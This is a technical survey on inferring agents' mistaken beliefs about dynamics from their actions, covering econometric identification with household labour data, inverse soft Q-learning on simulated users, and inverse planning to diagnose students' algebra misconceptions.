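Even when an agent has only one goal, its choices can change as it has less time left. A woman deciding whether to work at 45 has to consider how her choice will affect her household's income for many years, but a year before retirement she has to consider only one more year. The values of future states therefore change from year to year, much as they would if her goal changed, even though her beliefs and the reward stay the same. An and colleagues use this variation to estimate beliefs.

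The log-odds equation for two actions $a$ and $b$ holds in every period $t$, with the next period's values $V_{t+1}$ in place of $V$. An and colleagues don't know the reward, so they subtract the previous period's equation, which cancels the reward because it doesn't change with time. The resulting equation relates the change in the log-odds to the product of the change in future values and the difference between the agent's beliefs about the two actions.

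The future values are still unknown, but the agent's beliefs also determine how they change from one period to the next. The value of a state in one period depends on the reward for $b$, the probability of choosing $b$ and the values the agent expects in the next period. An and colleagues combine the two relationships to eliminate the values. This leaves equations that contain only the beliefs and the choice probabilities from three successive periods, which they can solve by inverting a matrix.

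This requires two rank conditions, which ensure that the equations contain enough independent information. First, the agent must believe that at least two actions differ sufficiently in their consequences across states. If it thought that working and staying at home led to the same future incomes, changes in future values wouldn't affect its choice between them. Second, the agent's choice probabilities must change over time in enough different ways. An observer can test the second condition on the data, and it fails completely when the agent behaves the same way in every period.

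The observer must also know what the agent believes about one action in one state, because the common shift, a chance that is the same for every action and state, has no effect on choices in any period. A deadline therefore doesn't help identify it, but knowing a single next-state distribution fixes $c$ for every action and state. The larger ambiguity disappears under the rank conditions. The commuter's possible delay and through train cancel out only if reaching the centre is worth the same at every step, which stops being true as a deadline approaches.

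The number of periods needed depends on what else the observer knows:

| What the observer knows about the agent's beliefs | Last period missing from the data | Last period in the data |
|---|---|---|
| One action in one state | $2S$ periods (Theorem 1) | $2S-2$ periods and the last one |
| One action in every state | $S+1$ periods (Theorem 2) | $S-1$ periods and the last one |

The last period helps because the agent then has no future to consider, so its choices reveal its preferences directly. The corollaries for this case require $2S-2$ and $S-1$ periods, not counting the last one. The last period can't count because, with two states and a known action, $S-1$ would be a single period, and choices in the last period contain no information about beliefs. If the observer knows the reward from the start, the first subtraction is unnecessary and Theorem 1 needs one fewer period.

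An and colleagues assume the discount factor is known for most of their results. They also show that an observer can estimate it along with the agent's remaining beliefs if the observer knows the agent's beliefs about one action in every state and has the $2S$ periods of Theorem 1.

### When there is no deadline

An agent with an infinite horizon makes the same choices in a given state at every date, so the observer needs another source of variation. An and colleagues add a second state variable $w$, such as a feature of the wider economy. The agent must predict $w$ correctly, and $w$ must change independently of $x$, the variable the agent may be wrong about. The observer must also know the agent's beliefs about one action in every state.

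Different values of $w$ then serve roughly the same purpose as different tasks, because they change how much each value of $x$ is worth to the agent. The reward is again unknown, so An and colleagues assume it is linear in $w$. Comparing three neighbouring values of $w$ cancels the reward, and the remaining equations determine the beliefs if another matrix is invertible. The variable $w$ must take at least two more values than $x$. An observer who knew the reward wouldn't need to assume linearity.

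### Tests on simulated agents

Identification means that unlimited data would give the right answer. To test estimation with limited data, An and colleagues simulated between 300 and 2,500 agents who chose between two actions in three states over six periods. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times and estimated beliefs and preferences together by maximum likelihood, finding the values that made the simulated choices most probable.

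They conclude that the estimator performs well, and their results for preferences support this. With 2,500 agents who held wrong beliefs, and with one belief known in advance, the average estimates of the three preference parameters were −2.00, 0.40 and 2.13. The true values were −2, 0.4 and 2.1.

The estimates of the beliefs were much worse. Their standard errors ranged from 0.09 to 0.39, which is very large for a probability. The agents believed that one of the actions had a 0.6 probability of keeping them in the middle state, but the average estimate was 0.43 with 300 agents and 0.35 with 2,500, so it got further from the truth as the sample grew. (The paper's text and tables list different true beliefs. This report uses those in the tables.) When An and colleagues assumed that they knew the beliefs about the other action in every state, the average estimate was 0.56, with a standard error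 of 0.22.

Simulations with an infinite horizon gave similarly imprecise results. With 2,500 agents, the two estimated beliefs were 0.72 and 0.35, close to the true values of 0.7 and 0.3, but their standard errors were 0.31 and 0.40. A study of this size would be unlikely to show whether a particular agent was optimistic or pessimistic.

### What American households seemed to believe about their income

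An and colleagues then applied the deadline method to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. They used 1,767 women aged 39 to 60, each observed for at least six years, and assumed that 60 was the last age at which a household decided whether the wife would work. They classed household income as low (up to $17,000 a year), medium (up to $150,000) or high. The discount factor was 0.95. The method requires one belief to be known, so they assumed that high-income households with a working wife predicted their future income correctly.

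The table gives the estimated beliefs about next year's income, followed by the real frequencies, in per cent.

| Income now and wife's choice | Low next year | Medium next year | High next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, not working | 39.4 / 74.7 | 35.5 / 25.0 | 25.2 / 0.2 |
| Low, working | 56.5 / 75.2 | 28.3 / 24.7 | 15.2 / 0.2 |
| Medium, not working | 24.3 / 6.9 | 55.6 / 92.1 | 20.1 / 1.1 |
| Medium, working | 33.0 / 3.9 | 43.2 / 94.7 | 23.8 / 1.4 |
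| High, not working | 45.0 / 0.7 | 30.5 / 23.7 | 24.5 / 75.6 |
| High, working | assumed correct | assumed correct | assumed correct |

On these estimates, households expected their income to change far more than it did. Low-income households were too optimistic and high-income households too pessimistic about what would happen if the wife did not work. The published version of the study concludes that workers do not hold rational expectations about changes in their income.

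To find out how much these errors mattered, An and colleagues kept the estimated preferences and replaced the estimated beliefs with the real frequencies. The predicted share of women working at age 55 rose from 45.9% to 47.5% in low-income households and from 63.0% to 64.6% in medium-income ones, but fell from 65.0% to 61.2% in high-income ones. According to the estimates, low- and medium-income households thought they were more likely to have a low income next year if the wife worked, so correcting their beliefs makes work more attractive. The estimates also imply that high-income households thought they would probably lose their high income if the wife stopped working, when in fact they would usually have kept it, so correcting their beliefs has the opposite effect.

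Some of these estimated beliefs seem implausible. A household living on $17,000 or less would have to expect a one in four chance of earning more than $150,000 the next year if the wife stayed at home, and a lower chance if she worked. In the counterfactual, replacing nearly all of a household's beliefs changes its choices by only a few percentage points. Its choices are therefore weak evidence about its beliefs, which could explain the implausible estimates.

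The deadline also has little effect until near the end. In the simulated choices of high-income households, the share of women working falls by less than 0.1 percentage points between ages 55 and 56, 0.8 points between 58 and 59, and 2.9 points between 59 and 60. Fewer than 5% of the survey's observations come from these households, at most about 50 at each age, so the sampling error in the share working at any one age is around 7 points. The estimator pools all the ages, but the standard errors that An and colleagues report for the beliefs, between 0.02 and 0.12, are still surprisingly small.

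The method also assumes that preferences stay the same from age 39 to 60. If women come to like work less as they age, perhaps because of their health, the method will attribute the change in their choices to the approaching deadline and adjust the estimated beliefs to fit. It treats all households in the sample as sharing one set of beliefs. An and colleagues prove that an observer could separate a known number of types with different beliefs or preferences, but they didn't do so here because the sample was small.

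### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Most economists who study such choices assume rational expectations, so they don't have to infer beliefs from choices. Magnac and Thesmar make this assumption but call it "quite a strong assumption". *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) describes it as standard in the field. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), which studies whether people overvalue the present, uses it to obtain their expectations directly from observed transitions.

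One defence is that people learn, but Magnac and Thesmar point out that people can't learn from experience what would have followed from choices that nobody makes. They can learn from others who are in the same observable situation but choose differently, provided that the unobserved influences on those people's choices don't persist or affect what happens next. An and colleagues, following the economist Charles Manski, add that this learning fails if conditions change between generations or if people can't see their predecessors' full histories.

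If the assumption is wrong, more data do not correct the error. In the simulations with mistaken agents, An and colleagues also estimated preferences as if the agents' beliefs were correct. Their estimates of the three preference parameters were off by 27%, 40% and 22%, and the errors were about as large with 2,500 agents as with 300. In the household survey, women with high incomes seem to value work most under the assumption, while women with medium incomes seem to value it most without it, although the standard errors are too large to be sure of either ranking.

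Surveys that ask people what they expect are another way to identify their beliefs, but such surveys are rare, and economists can't go back and question the people in old datasets. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, shows that an analyst can also identify mistaken beliefs by offering varied menus of options and recording both the choices and what happens afterwards. However, his agents can't influence the events they are predicting, so their mistakes are about the world in general rather than the effects of their own actions.

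In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a "strong identifying assumption" and note that newer machine learning methods often rely on it implicitly. Methods that use recorded transitions directly, without estimating transition probabilities, still assume that those transitions match what the person expected. Rawat and Rust find little work on distinguishing mistaken beliefs from an inability to find the best action. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) describes only a few economic studies that allow beliefs to be wrong, including the work of An and colleagues and a 2024 study that calculates ranges of answers that remain valid when people's beliefs differ from the real probabilities.

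## Fitting internal dynamics through the soft Q-function

The direct way to infer an agent's beliefs about dynamics is to guess them, solve the soft Bellman equation for each task, compute how probable the resulting policy makes the recorded actions, and improve the guess. Herman and colleagues use this method, solving the equation again after every small change. This is practical with a few dozen states, but no table can hold a value for every position and speed of a car. Reddy and colleagues avoid the repeated solving with inverse soft Q-learning, which adjusts the beliefs and the Q-values together.

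### Linking actions to beliefs

The observer needs demonstrations on $n$ tasks and the reward function $R_i$ of each task $i$. The observer chooses the discount factor and sets the temperature to 1. The scale of the rewards then matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect on choices as halving the temperature.

The unknowns are a soft Q-function $Q_{\theta_i}$ for each task and a single transition model $T_\phi$, the agent's internal dynamics, which all the tasks share. The Q-functions differ because a square next to the target in one task may be far from it in another. The parameters $\theta_i$ and $\phi$ may be the entries of a table or the weights of a neural network.

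The main aim is to make the recorded actions as probable as possible under the soft-optimal policies $\pi_{\theta_i}$ that the Q-functions imply. On its own this would be mere imitation, because the Q-functions could match the action frequencies without any reference to $T_\phi$. The beliefs enter through the soft Bellman error, which is the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation:

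$$\delta_i(s,a)=Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)-\sum_{s'}T_\phi(s'\mid s,a)\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_{\theta_i}(s')\big]$$

If this error is zero for every task, state and action, the Q-values are exactly those of an agent who believes $T_\phi$. Ideally, the observer would maximise the probability of the actions subject to that constraint. Reddy and colleagues use the penalty method instead, a standard technique that allows violations of a constraint but adds a charge for them. They minimise the cost

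$$c(\theta,\phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}_i}-\log\pi_{\theta_i}(a\mid s)\;+\;\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2$$

where $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains the demonstrations for task $i$ and $\rho$ is the penalty weight. With continuous states, the sum over states becomes an integral.

The safe and risky options from the earlier examples show how the two terms work together. The safe option gives a reward of 4, the risky one gives a reward of 10 with a probability the agent believes is $p$, and the agent takes the risky option 73.1% of the time. Suppose the search starts at $p=0.2$, with a Q-value of 4 for the safe option and 2 for the risky one. These Q-values make the observed choices improbable, so the optimiser raises the risky option's Q-value and lowers the safe one's. The risky option's Q-value is now above $10p$, which adds to the penalty, so the optimiser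 also raises $p$. The search ends at $p=0.5$, with a Q-value of 4 for the safe option and 5 for the risky one. These Q-values fit the choices as well as possible, and both Bellman errors are zero.

### What the penalty weight trades off

Every positive $\rho$ gives the same answer in that example because one belief explains the choices perfectly. The weight matters when no single belief can explain all the choices perfectly. Suppose the observer adds a second task, in which the safe option gives a reward of 6, and the agent still takes the risky option 73.1% of the time. The choices in the first task imply a belief of 0.5, and those in the second imply a belief of 0.7.

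With a very small weight, the Q-functions match the choices in both tasks exactly and the estimate of $p$ is 0.60, but every Q-value differs by 0.5 from the value this belief implies. With a very large weight, the Q-values have to follow from the belief, and the estimate is 0.62. The model then predicts that the agent takes the risky option 90% of the time in the first task and 56% in the second.

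The two estimates are close, but with the small weight the fitted Q-functions hide the misfit, because they make the model appear to explain the agent perfectly. An observer can detect the misfit by solving the soft Bellman equation from scratch under the recovered belief and comparing the resulting policy with the agent's choices. A belief of 0.60 implies choice rates of 88% and 50%. A very large weight makes the optimiser slow to fit the actions, because most of each update goes towards reducing the Bellman errors.

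Reddy and colleagues give no rule for choosing $\rho$. They set it to 0.002 in one simulation and 2 in another. The right value also depends on the amount of data, because only the first term of the objective grows with each demonstration.

Small Bellman errors can also add up over many steps. For the ordinary Bellman equation, Rawat and Rust give a bound on the error in a state's value of the largest Bellman error divided by $1-\gamma$. The same bound holds for the soft version. With a discount factor of 0.99, Bellman errors of 0.01 can make the values wrong by as much as 1. This does no harm if every value is wrong by the same amount, since the agent's choices depend only on differences between values, but errors that vary between states can distort the estimated beliefs.

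In the published reviews of the 2018 NeurIPS paper, one referee called the penalty method "simple but rather inefficient and unstable". Another argued that the Bellman error is in effect a second objective, and that calling it a constraint optimistically assumes it can reach zero.

Benac and colleagues replace the penalty with the hard constraints described earlier, which set margins between used and avoided treatments. On intensive care records, their method took about 2 seconds and broke none of the constraints, whereas the method of Herman and colleagues took 118 seconds and broke 47. Herman and colleagues' method also assigned a probability of 1 to one particular state following a treatment that the doctors had never given in a certain condition. However, the goal was to estimate the patients' real responses rather than the doctors' beliefs, so the results don't show that hard constraints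 recover mistaken beliefs better.

### Continuous states

The objective is hard to compute when states are continuous because the penalty sums Bellman errors over infinitely many states, and each Bellman error contains an average over infinitely many possible next states.

Reddy and colleagues deal with the first difficulty by constraint sampling. They run a random policy in the real environment and penalise Bellman errors only at the states and actions it produces. Elsewhere, only the neural network's generalisation from similar states can keep the Q-functions consistent. A random policy may rarely reach the states that matter most, such as those close to the target at high speed, and one of the NeurIPS referees objected that the choice of this policy would strongly affect the sample. A mistaken agent may also expect to reach states that never occur in reality. The values of its actions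 depend on those states, but the sample won't include them.

To address the second difficulty, they assume the agent's internal dynamics are deterministic, so the average over next states becomes a single term. The model therefore can't represent an agent who is unsure what will happen next. A driver who thinks a stretch of road is equally likely to be dry or icy will brake early to be safe, and an observer using a deterministic model would conclude that the driver is certain the road is fairly slippery. Another referee pointed to evidence that people take uncertainty into account when they move.

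Reddy and colleagues mention that one could instead estimate the average by sampling next states. However, squaring an error based on a single sampled state adds the variance of the sampled values to the penalty, which would favour beliefs with less uncertainty. Letcher and colleagues avoid this bias in a related method by drawing two independent next states and multiplying the two errors. Both samples come from the fitted model, so drawing the second takes little extra computation.

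The actions in these experiments are discrete, such as key presses. Reddy and colleagues say that existing sampling methods could extend the algorithm to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wei, Zeng and colleagues disagree that this extension is straightforward.

### Misbeliefs as mixed-up controls

When several beliefs fit the demonstrations equally well, the inferred belief may depend on where the search starts. Letcher and colleagues prove this for their method, which minimises the same kind of squared Bellman error but takes the agent's Q-values as given. Any part of the transition table that the Q-values don't determine keeps its initial value. If inverse soft Q-learning behaves similarly, an observer who starts the search from the real dynamics will tend to conclude that the agent's beliefs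 were correct wherever the data don't determine them.

Reddy and colleagues reduce the number of beliefs that fit by using several tasks, for the reasons given in the previous section, and by restricting which beliefs are possible. They call the restriction an action-intent prior. It assumes that the agent knows what can happen in the environment but may be wrong about which action makes it happen:

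$$T_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a^{\text{int}}}T^{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a^{\text{int}})\,f_\phi(a^{\text{int}}\mid s,a)$$

Here $a$ is the action the agent takes and $a^{\text{int}}$ is the intended action, the one the agent would have taken if it had known the real dynamics. $f_\phi$ gives the probability of each intended action. If a player presses "left" believing that it moves the piece down, then $f_\phi(\text{down}\mid s,\text{left})=1$. If the player is unsure whether "left" moves the piece left or down, $f_\phi$ can give each a probability of one half.

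The observer now estimates $f_\phi$ instead of a whole transition table. On a grid with 49 squares and four moves, this reduces the unknowns from 9,408 to 588. But the observer must know the real dynamics, which the unrestricted method does not require on a grid.

The formula can represent any mix-up between controls, including one that varies from place to place, but not a belief in an effect that no available action has. On sheet ice, no pressure on the brake stops the car sharply, so the observer could not conclude that the driver expects hard braking to do so. If every key in a game moves the piece, the formula also can't represent a player's belief that one of them is broken and does nothing. Although Reddy and colleagues describe the prior as encouraging beliefs similar to the real dynamics, it doesn't favour small mix-ups over large ones, so confusing two keys is as acceptable as confusing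 all four.

The observer can sometimes take a shortcut by solving the task under the real dynamics and then finding the mapping from pressed keys to intended moves that best fits the actions. This gives the right values if the player's mix-up of the keys is one-to-one and the reward depends only on where the agent is and where it goes. The player then believes that every real move is available, only on a different key, so each square is worth as much to the player as to someone who knows the controls. If the player thinks that two keys do the same thing, or that a key works only some of the time, the values change and the observer has to solve for them under the player's own beliefs.

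### Scrambled keys on a grid

Reddy and colleagues tested the algorithm where exact answers were available by simulating a user on the 7 by 7 grid from the earlier examples. Each of four keys moves the user one square. The user earns a reward for getting closer to the target, in addition to the bonus for reaching it and the penalty for leaving the grid. An attempt lasts at most 100 steps. Any of the 49 squares can be the target, so there are 49 tasks.

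Reddy and colleagues created two kinds of mistaken user by scrambling the keys at random. The globally scrambled user has the same wrong idea about the keys everywhere, such as that "left" moves down. The locally scrambled user's confusion depends on the square. Both choose sensibly given their beliefs. The researchers collected 1,000 demonstrations per task, varied the number of tasks from 1 to 49, and ran the algorithm with and without the action-intent prior. They then measured how often the recovered model predicted the next square the user expected.

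The recovered models became more accurate as the number of tasks increased, and the global scramble was much easier to recover than the local one. The second result is a little surprising, because a table with separate entries for every square doesn't use the fact that the global scramble is the same everywhere. Reddy and colleagues don't explain it, but users with the local scramble may go round in circles more often, which would leave fewer demonstrations from some squares.

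The action-intent prior sometimes improved accuracy when the scramble was global, but its effect varied when the scramble was local. The prior's formula can represent both kinds of scramble exactly, so the prior can't have caused the mixed results by ruling out the correct belief.

This test is easy in one respect. If each key is mapped to a different move, as the word "scrambled" suggests, the user's mistaken beliefs about the keys don't change the value of any square. The algorithm has to infer which move the user expects from each key, but not how a mistaken belief about one part of the grid changes the value of another part.

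The simulation also gives little guidance on choosing the penalty weight, which was 0.002. With the cost function as written, a Bellman error of 1 for every combination of square and key would add only about 0.2 to a task's cost, which is small next to the log-probabilities of all the actions in 1,000 demonstrations. A penalty this light does little harm when the user's choices follow from one fixed belief. People's choices may not, and the light penalty could then produce the hidden misfit described above.

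### Steering without inertia

The second simulation has continuous states and gives the user a misbelief like the one psychologists have found in people's judgments about moving objects. The user steers a point mass around a square with sides of length 1, trying to reach a target as quickly as possible. The state is the mass's position $(x,y)$ and velocity $(v_x,v_y)$, and the four arrow keys each apply a control $u$ of size 0.01 in one direction. Each attempt begins with the mass at rest at a random position and ends when the mass comes within 0.02 of the target, when it leaves the square, or after 200 steps.

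The dynamics are linear, and the horizontal part is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+a_{13}v_{x,t}+b_{11}u_{x,t},\qquad v_{x,t+1}=a_{33}v_{x,t}+b_{31}u_{x,t}$$

The vertical part has the same form with its own four coefficients. In reality, a key press changes the velocity, and the mass keeps moving until another press slows it down. The user believes that a key press moves the mass directly and that any velocity disappears after one step.

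If the user pressed "right" ten times from rest, they would expect the mass to move 0.1 and stop. Instead, it would move 0.45 and still be travelling at 0.1 per step, fast enough to leave the square within six more steps. Because the user doesn't understand inertia, they keep pressing towards the target until the last moment instead of braking well before it. In simulation, the mass therefore oscillated around the target or flew out of the square.

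Reddy and colleagues collected 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 targets, represented the Q-functions with small neural networks, and sampled the constraints from 500 runs of a random policy. They recovered all eight coefficients of the user's internal dynamics correctly:

| Coefficients | What they control | Real value | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_{13}, a_{24}$ | How far the current velocity carries the mass in one step | 1 | 1 |
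| $a_{33}, a_{44}$ | How much of the velocity remains after one step | 1 | 0 |
| $b_{11}, b_{22}$ | How far a key press moves the mass directly | 0 | 1 |
| $b_{31}, b_{42}$ | How much a key press changes the velocity | 1 | 0 |

The action-intent prior could not have produced this result. In the real dynamics, the next position depends only on the current position and velocity, so no key has the immediate effect on position that the user expects.

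Two design choices made the coefficients easier to recover. The fitted model had the same linear form as the user's beliefs, with only eight numbers to find. Reddy and colleagues also restricted each number to lie between 0 and 1, and every correct answer was either 0 or 1, so an estimate that tended to overshoot would have stopped at the right value. It would have been a harder test if the user had underestimated inertia instead of ignoring it, for example by thinking that 60% of the velocity remained after each step.

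The simulated users in both experiments also fit the algorithm's assumptions. They choose actions by a softmax rule, plan under one fixed belief about the dynamics, and never update that belief, even after dozens of presses of a key that does something unexpected. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can find the right beliefs when its assumptions hold, but they don't test whether the assumptions hold for people. People also couldn't supply as much data as the simulated users did. Each player in the Lunar Lander study, which tested the same algorithm on a video game, gave 45 demonstrations, while the simulated user with the point mass gave 49,000.

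### Larger models of the world

The Q-functions can be neural networks of any size, but the models of the agent's beliefs in these experiments are small. Reddy and colleagues say these models have at most seven parameters for continuous tasks, although they list eight for the point mass. They write that fitting more parameters would require a better way to rule out wrong solutions than using several tasks or the action-intent prior.

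As of December 2026, no published method appears to recover a large, unrestricted and mistaken model of the world from actions alone. Researchers have scaled up parts of the idea by changing the problem. Wei and colleagues fit neural network models of an expert's beliefs about the dynamics of running and hopping robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They estimate the reward at the same time, and add a term to the objective that favours beliefs under which the recorded transitions are probable.

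On a 5 by 5 grid, they found that when that term was weak, the fitted beliefs included diagonal moves, which the environment does not allow. These moves mostly pointed towards the goal. A stronger term made them rarer, but it works by pulling the estimated beliefs towards the real dynamics, so it would also tend to erase a misbelief that the agent really had. Wei and colleagues judged their robot experiments by how well the learned policies performed, not by whether the recovered beliefs were right.

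*P-learning*, the 2026 method of Letcher and colleagues, uses the Q-values of a trained artificial agent instead of fitting its actions. It therefore can't be applied directly to people, whose Q-values aren't available. With only four goals, it recovered a highly accurate model of a simulated two-jointed arm. In a second environment, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to reach certain positions and another to reach certain velocities. The two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. The experiment doesn't show whether both agents had acquired the same false belief or the extraction method caused the shared error.

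Another approach, used in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), is to do the planning in advance by training agents for a range of possible task parameters, and then look for the parameters whose agent best matches the observed behaviour. This infers rewards and assumed dynamics together, even when the agent can see only part of the state. The test was again on a simulated agent. The observer has to know beforehand which parameters the agent might be wrong about.

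Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, apply a similar idea to driving. They assume that a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that omits some objects, such as a patch of ice, and they estimate the driver's tendency to ignore each kind of object. They predict what a driver who hasn't noticed a certain car would do by hiding that car from a pretrained driving policy, so they don't have to solve a new planning problem for every possible belief.

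They tested this on ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, with 215 simulated drivers, and recovered the three numbers describing each driver's biases from about 12 minutes of driving. In a simpler grid version, they could estimate a tendency to ignore ice or traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that the simulated drivers usually paid attention to parked cars whatever their bias, so their actions revealed little about it. The method can represent a driver who overlooks ice, but not one who sees it and overestimates the grip.

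## Choosing among a list of possible misconceptions

Teachers know many of the mistakes their students are likely to make, so they rarely need to consider every possible belief. An observer who knows the likely mistakes can list a few candidates for the internal dynamics, such as the real dynamics and some common misconceptions. The observer then solves the known task under each candidate and compares how well the resulting policies predict the student's actions. Rafferty and colleagues used this approach in their 2012 work on students.

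Call the candidates $T_1,\dots,T_K$, and let $\pi_k$ be the policy of a student who believes $T_k$. The observer first gives each candidate a prior probability $P(T_k)$, which can reflect how common each misconception is. Once the student has taken actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ in states $s_1,\dots,s_n$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of each candidate:

$$P(T_k\mid a,s)=\frac{P(T_k)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}P(T_j)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

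The product in the numerator is the probability that a student who believed $T_k$ would take all the recorded actions. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every candidate on the list, so the posterior probabilities sum to one.

Suppose there are two candidates, the correct model and one misconception, and the observer expects nine students in ten to hold the correct model. A student takes three actions. Under the correct model they have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25, which multiply to 0.015. Under the misconception they have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.21, so the actions are 14 times as likely under the misconception. Since the prior odds were 9 to 1 for the correct model, the posterior odds are 14 to 9 for the misconception, a probability of 61%. With even prior odds, the probability would have been 93%. Three more actions with the same probabilities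 would raise the 61% to 96%, so the prior matters less as the observer sees more actions.

The result also depends on the temperature. Suppose the student repeatedly picks an option that is worth 1 more than the alternative under one candidate and 1 less under the other. Three such choices give a likelihood ratio of about 20 at a temperature of 1 and about 160,000 at a temperature of 0.25. An observer who thinks students choose more carefully than they do will be far too confident in the diagnosis. LaMar (2014), in *Models for Understanding Student Thinking using Data from Complex Computerized Science Tasks*, notes that earlier studies assumed the same amount of noise for every participant.

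Choosing from a short list takes much less data than an unrestricted search, because an observer with ten candidates only has to tell ten policies apart. The result is also easy to interpret, because each candidate is a belief a teacher could put into words. However, the list grows quickly when a student can be wrong about several things at once. If each of eight buttons could have any of five effects, there would be 390,625 candidates.

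### Spaceships and microbes

To check the inferred beliefs against people's own reports, Rafferty and colleagues had twenty-five participants learn to control a spaceship by pressing buttons and watching what happened. Participants knew that each button either usually moved the ship in one particular direction or moved it in a random direction. Between practice periods, they planned six flights, entering a series of button presses for each to take the ship from one place to another. They could also report what they thought each button did by choosing from a menu.

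In 73% of flight plans, the most probable candidate matched the participant's stated beliefs about the buttons they used. Some misses were unavoidable because the button presses fitted more than one belief. For example, if a participant pressed A twice and B twice to move the ship two steps up and two steps right, A could mean "up" and B "right", or the reverse. In ambiguous cases, the model tended to give similar probabilities to all the beliefs that fitted, so reporting only the most probable one would hide how uncertain the diagnosis was.

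The longer account, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions*, found that the model was about as accurate as human observers in two laboratory experiments. According to Rafferty's doctoral thesis, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, feedback from the model also made learning more efficient.

The observer needs a different task to tell apart candidates that lead to the same policy. The thesis describes a way to predict how much players' actions would reveal about their knowledge before anyone plays a game. In a game about learning concepts, the best designs yielded up to twice as much information as a design chosen without this method.

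Rafferty and colleagues also applied the method to a published educational game. The player controls a microbe that must survive in a series of environments by buying mitochondria, which release energy from food, and chloroplasts, which capture energy from sunlight. Each candidate belief was a pair of numbers, the amounts of mitochondria and chloroplasts that the student thought best. The data came from 127 students at seven schools who played the level that introduces sunlight and later took a test on the content.

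The inferred beliefs predicted the students' test results. Students who seemed to favour moderate amounts of both did best, as expected, since the microbe needs both but wastes resources if it has too many. This is weaker evidence than the spaceship experiment, because nobody asked the students what they believed. A student who buys three chloroplasts will usually get an inferred belief close to three, so the purchases alone might have predicted the test results just as well.

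### Mistaken rules in algebra

Rafferty and Griffiths (2014), in *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning*, extended the method to solving linear equations. The state is the current equation, and the actions include moving a term to the other side and dividing by a coefficient. The goal is to solve the equation in as few steps as possible. A misconception is a wrong belief about what one of these actions does to the equation. The model includes four, which Rafferty and Griffiths took from earlier research on students' errors:

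| Action | Correct result | Result under the mistaken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Move a term in $2x+3=6$ | $2x=6-3$ | $2x=6+3$ |
| Divide by the coefficient in $2x=6$ | $x=3$ | $x=12$ |
| Multiply out $2(x+3)$ | $2x+6$ | $2x+3$ |
| Combine terms in $4+2x$ | No change | $6x$ |

Algebra gives more direct evidence of beliefs than driving on ice, because the student writes the next equation according to what they think the action does, while the car's next position depends on the road. Some steps are still ambiguous. A student who goes straight from $2x+3=6$ to $2x=9$ may have moved the 3 without changing its sign, or may have tried to subtract 3 from 6 and got it wrong. The model therefore has a separate parameter for arithmetic errors and uses patterns across many problems. A sixth parameter, the inverse temperature usually written $\beta$, measures how efficiently the student plans, and a value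 near zero means nearly random choices.

Reddy and colleagues describe this line of work as limited to a discrete set of candidates. That fits the spaceship experiment, but most of the algebra parameters are continuous, such as the probability that a student changes the sign correctly when moving a term. The researchers only have to list the kinds of mistake in advance. A probability of 0.7 is hard to interpret as a belief, because the student may be unsure of the rule or may know it and sometimes forget to apply it.

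In simulations, the median error was below 0.1 for five of the six parameters and below 0.25 for planning, which has a wider range. Rafferty and Griffiths then recruited people online to solve twenty equations each. The model could interpret more than 98% of their steps, and its estimates of arithmetic errors correlated with scores on a separate arithmetic worksheet.

### Does a diagnosis help students learn?

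In *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths (2016) tested whether people learned more when the model chose what they practised. They recruited 200 adults online, of whom 164 completed all three sessions. In the first session, each participant solved 24 equations, and the model used their work to estimate their skills. In the second, participants watched a short video about one skill and did 24 practice problems, half of them focused on that skill. One group worked on the skill the model rated weakest, and the other on a skill picked at random. In the third session, everyone solved 24 similar equations.

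The average score rose from 12.4 to 16.6, but the group with targeted feedback did not improve reliably more than the other group. The study had no group without feedback, so some of the overall improvement may have come from practice with the equations and the website.

Targeting could make little difference for many participants. About 35% had already mastered all five skills, using a cut-off of 0.85 on the model's scale, and 14% had mastered none. Among the remaining 51%, targeted feedback raised scores by 5.3 equations and random feedback by 3.0. This comparison is fairer than many subgroup analyses because the skill estimates predate the feedback, which the researchers assigned at random. But they looked at this subgroup only after finding no overall effect, and the result depends on the cut-off. At 0.9, the gains were 4.2 and 2.7, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

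In later experiments, Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths (2020) found that the model's assessments were consistent with those of experienced teachers (*Assessing Mathematics Misunderstandings via Bayesian Inverse Planning*). They describe listing the possible misunderstandings as the bottleneck in applying the method to a new subject. For fractions, they took the list from an existing model of how students calculate. An earlier report on this work, *Modeling students' fraction arithmetic strategies using inverse planning* (2019), estimated students' tendencies to make two specific mistakes, and the results agreed with manual classifications of the same answers.

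Other researchers have recently trained classifiers on examples labelled by people, which avoids having to model how students plan. The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025) describes a competition to identify mathematical misconceptions that attracted more than 1,850 teams. The best entries scored above 0.94 on a measure that gives full credit if the first guess is right and partial credit if the second or third is. Rittle-Johnson et al. (2025) built a test set of more than 52,000 student explanations, which experts had scored for misconceptions and other errors. These classifiers also depend on a list, because they can only identify misconceptions that have a label.

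### When the true belief is not on the list

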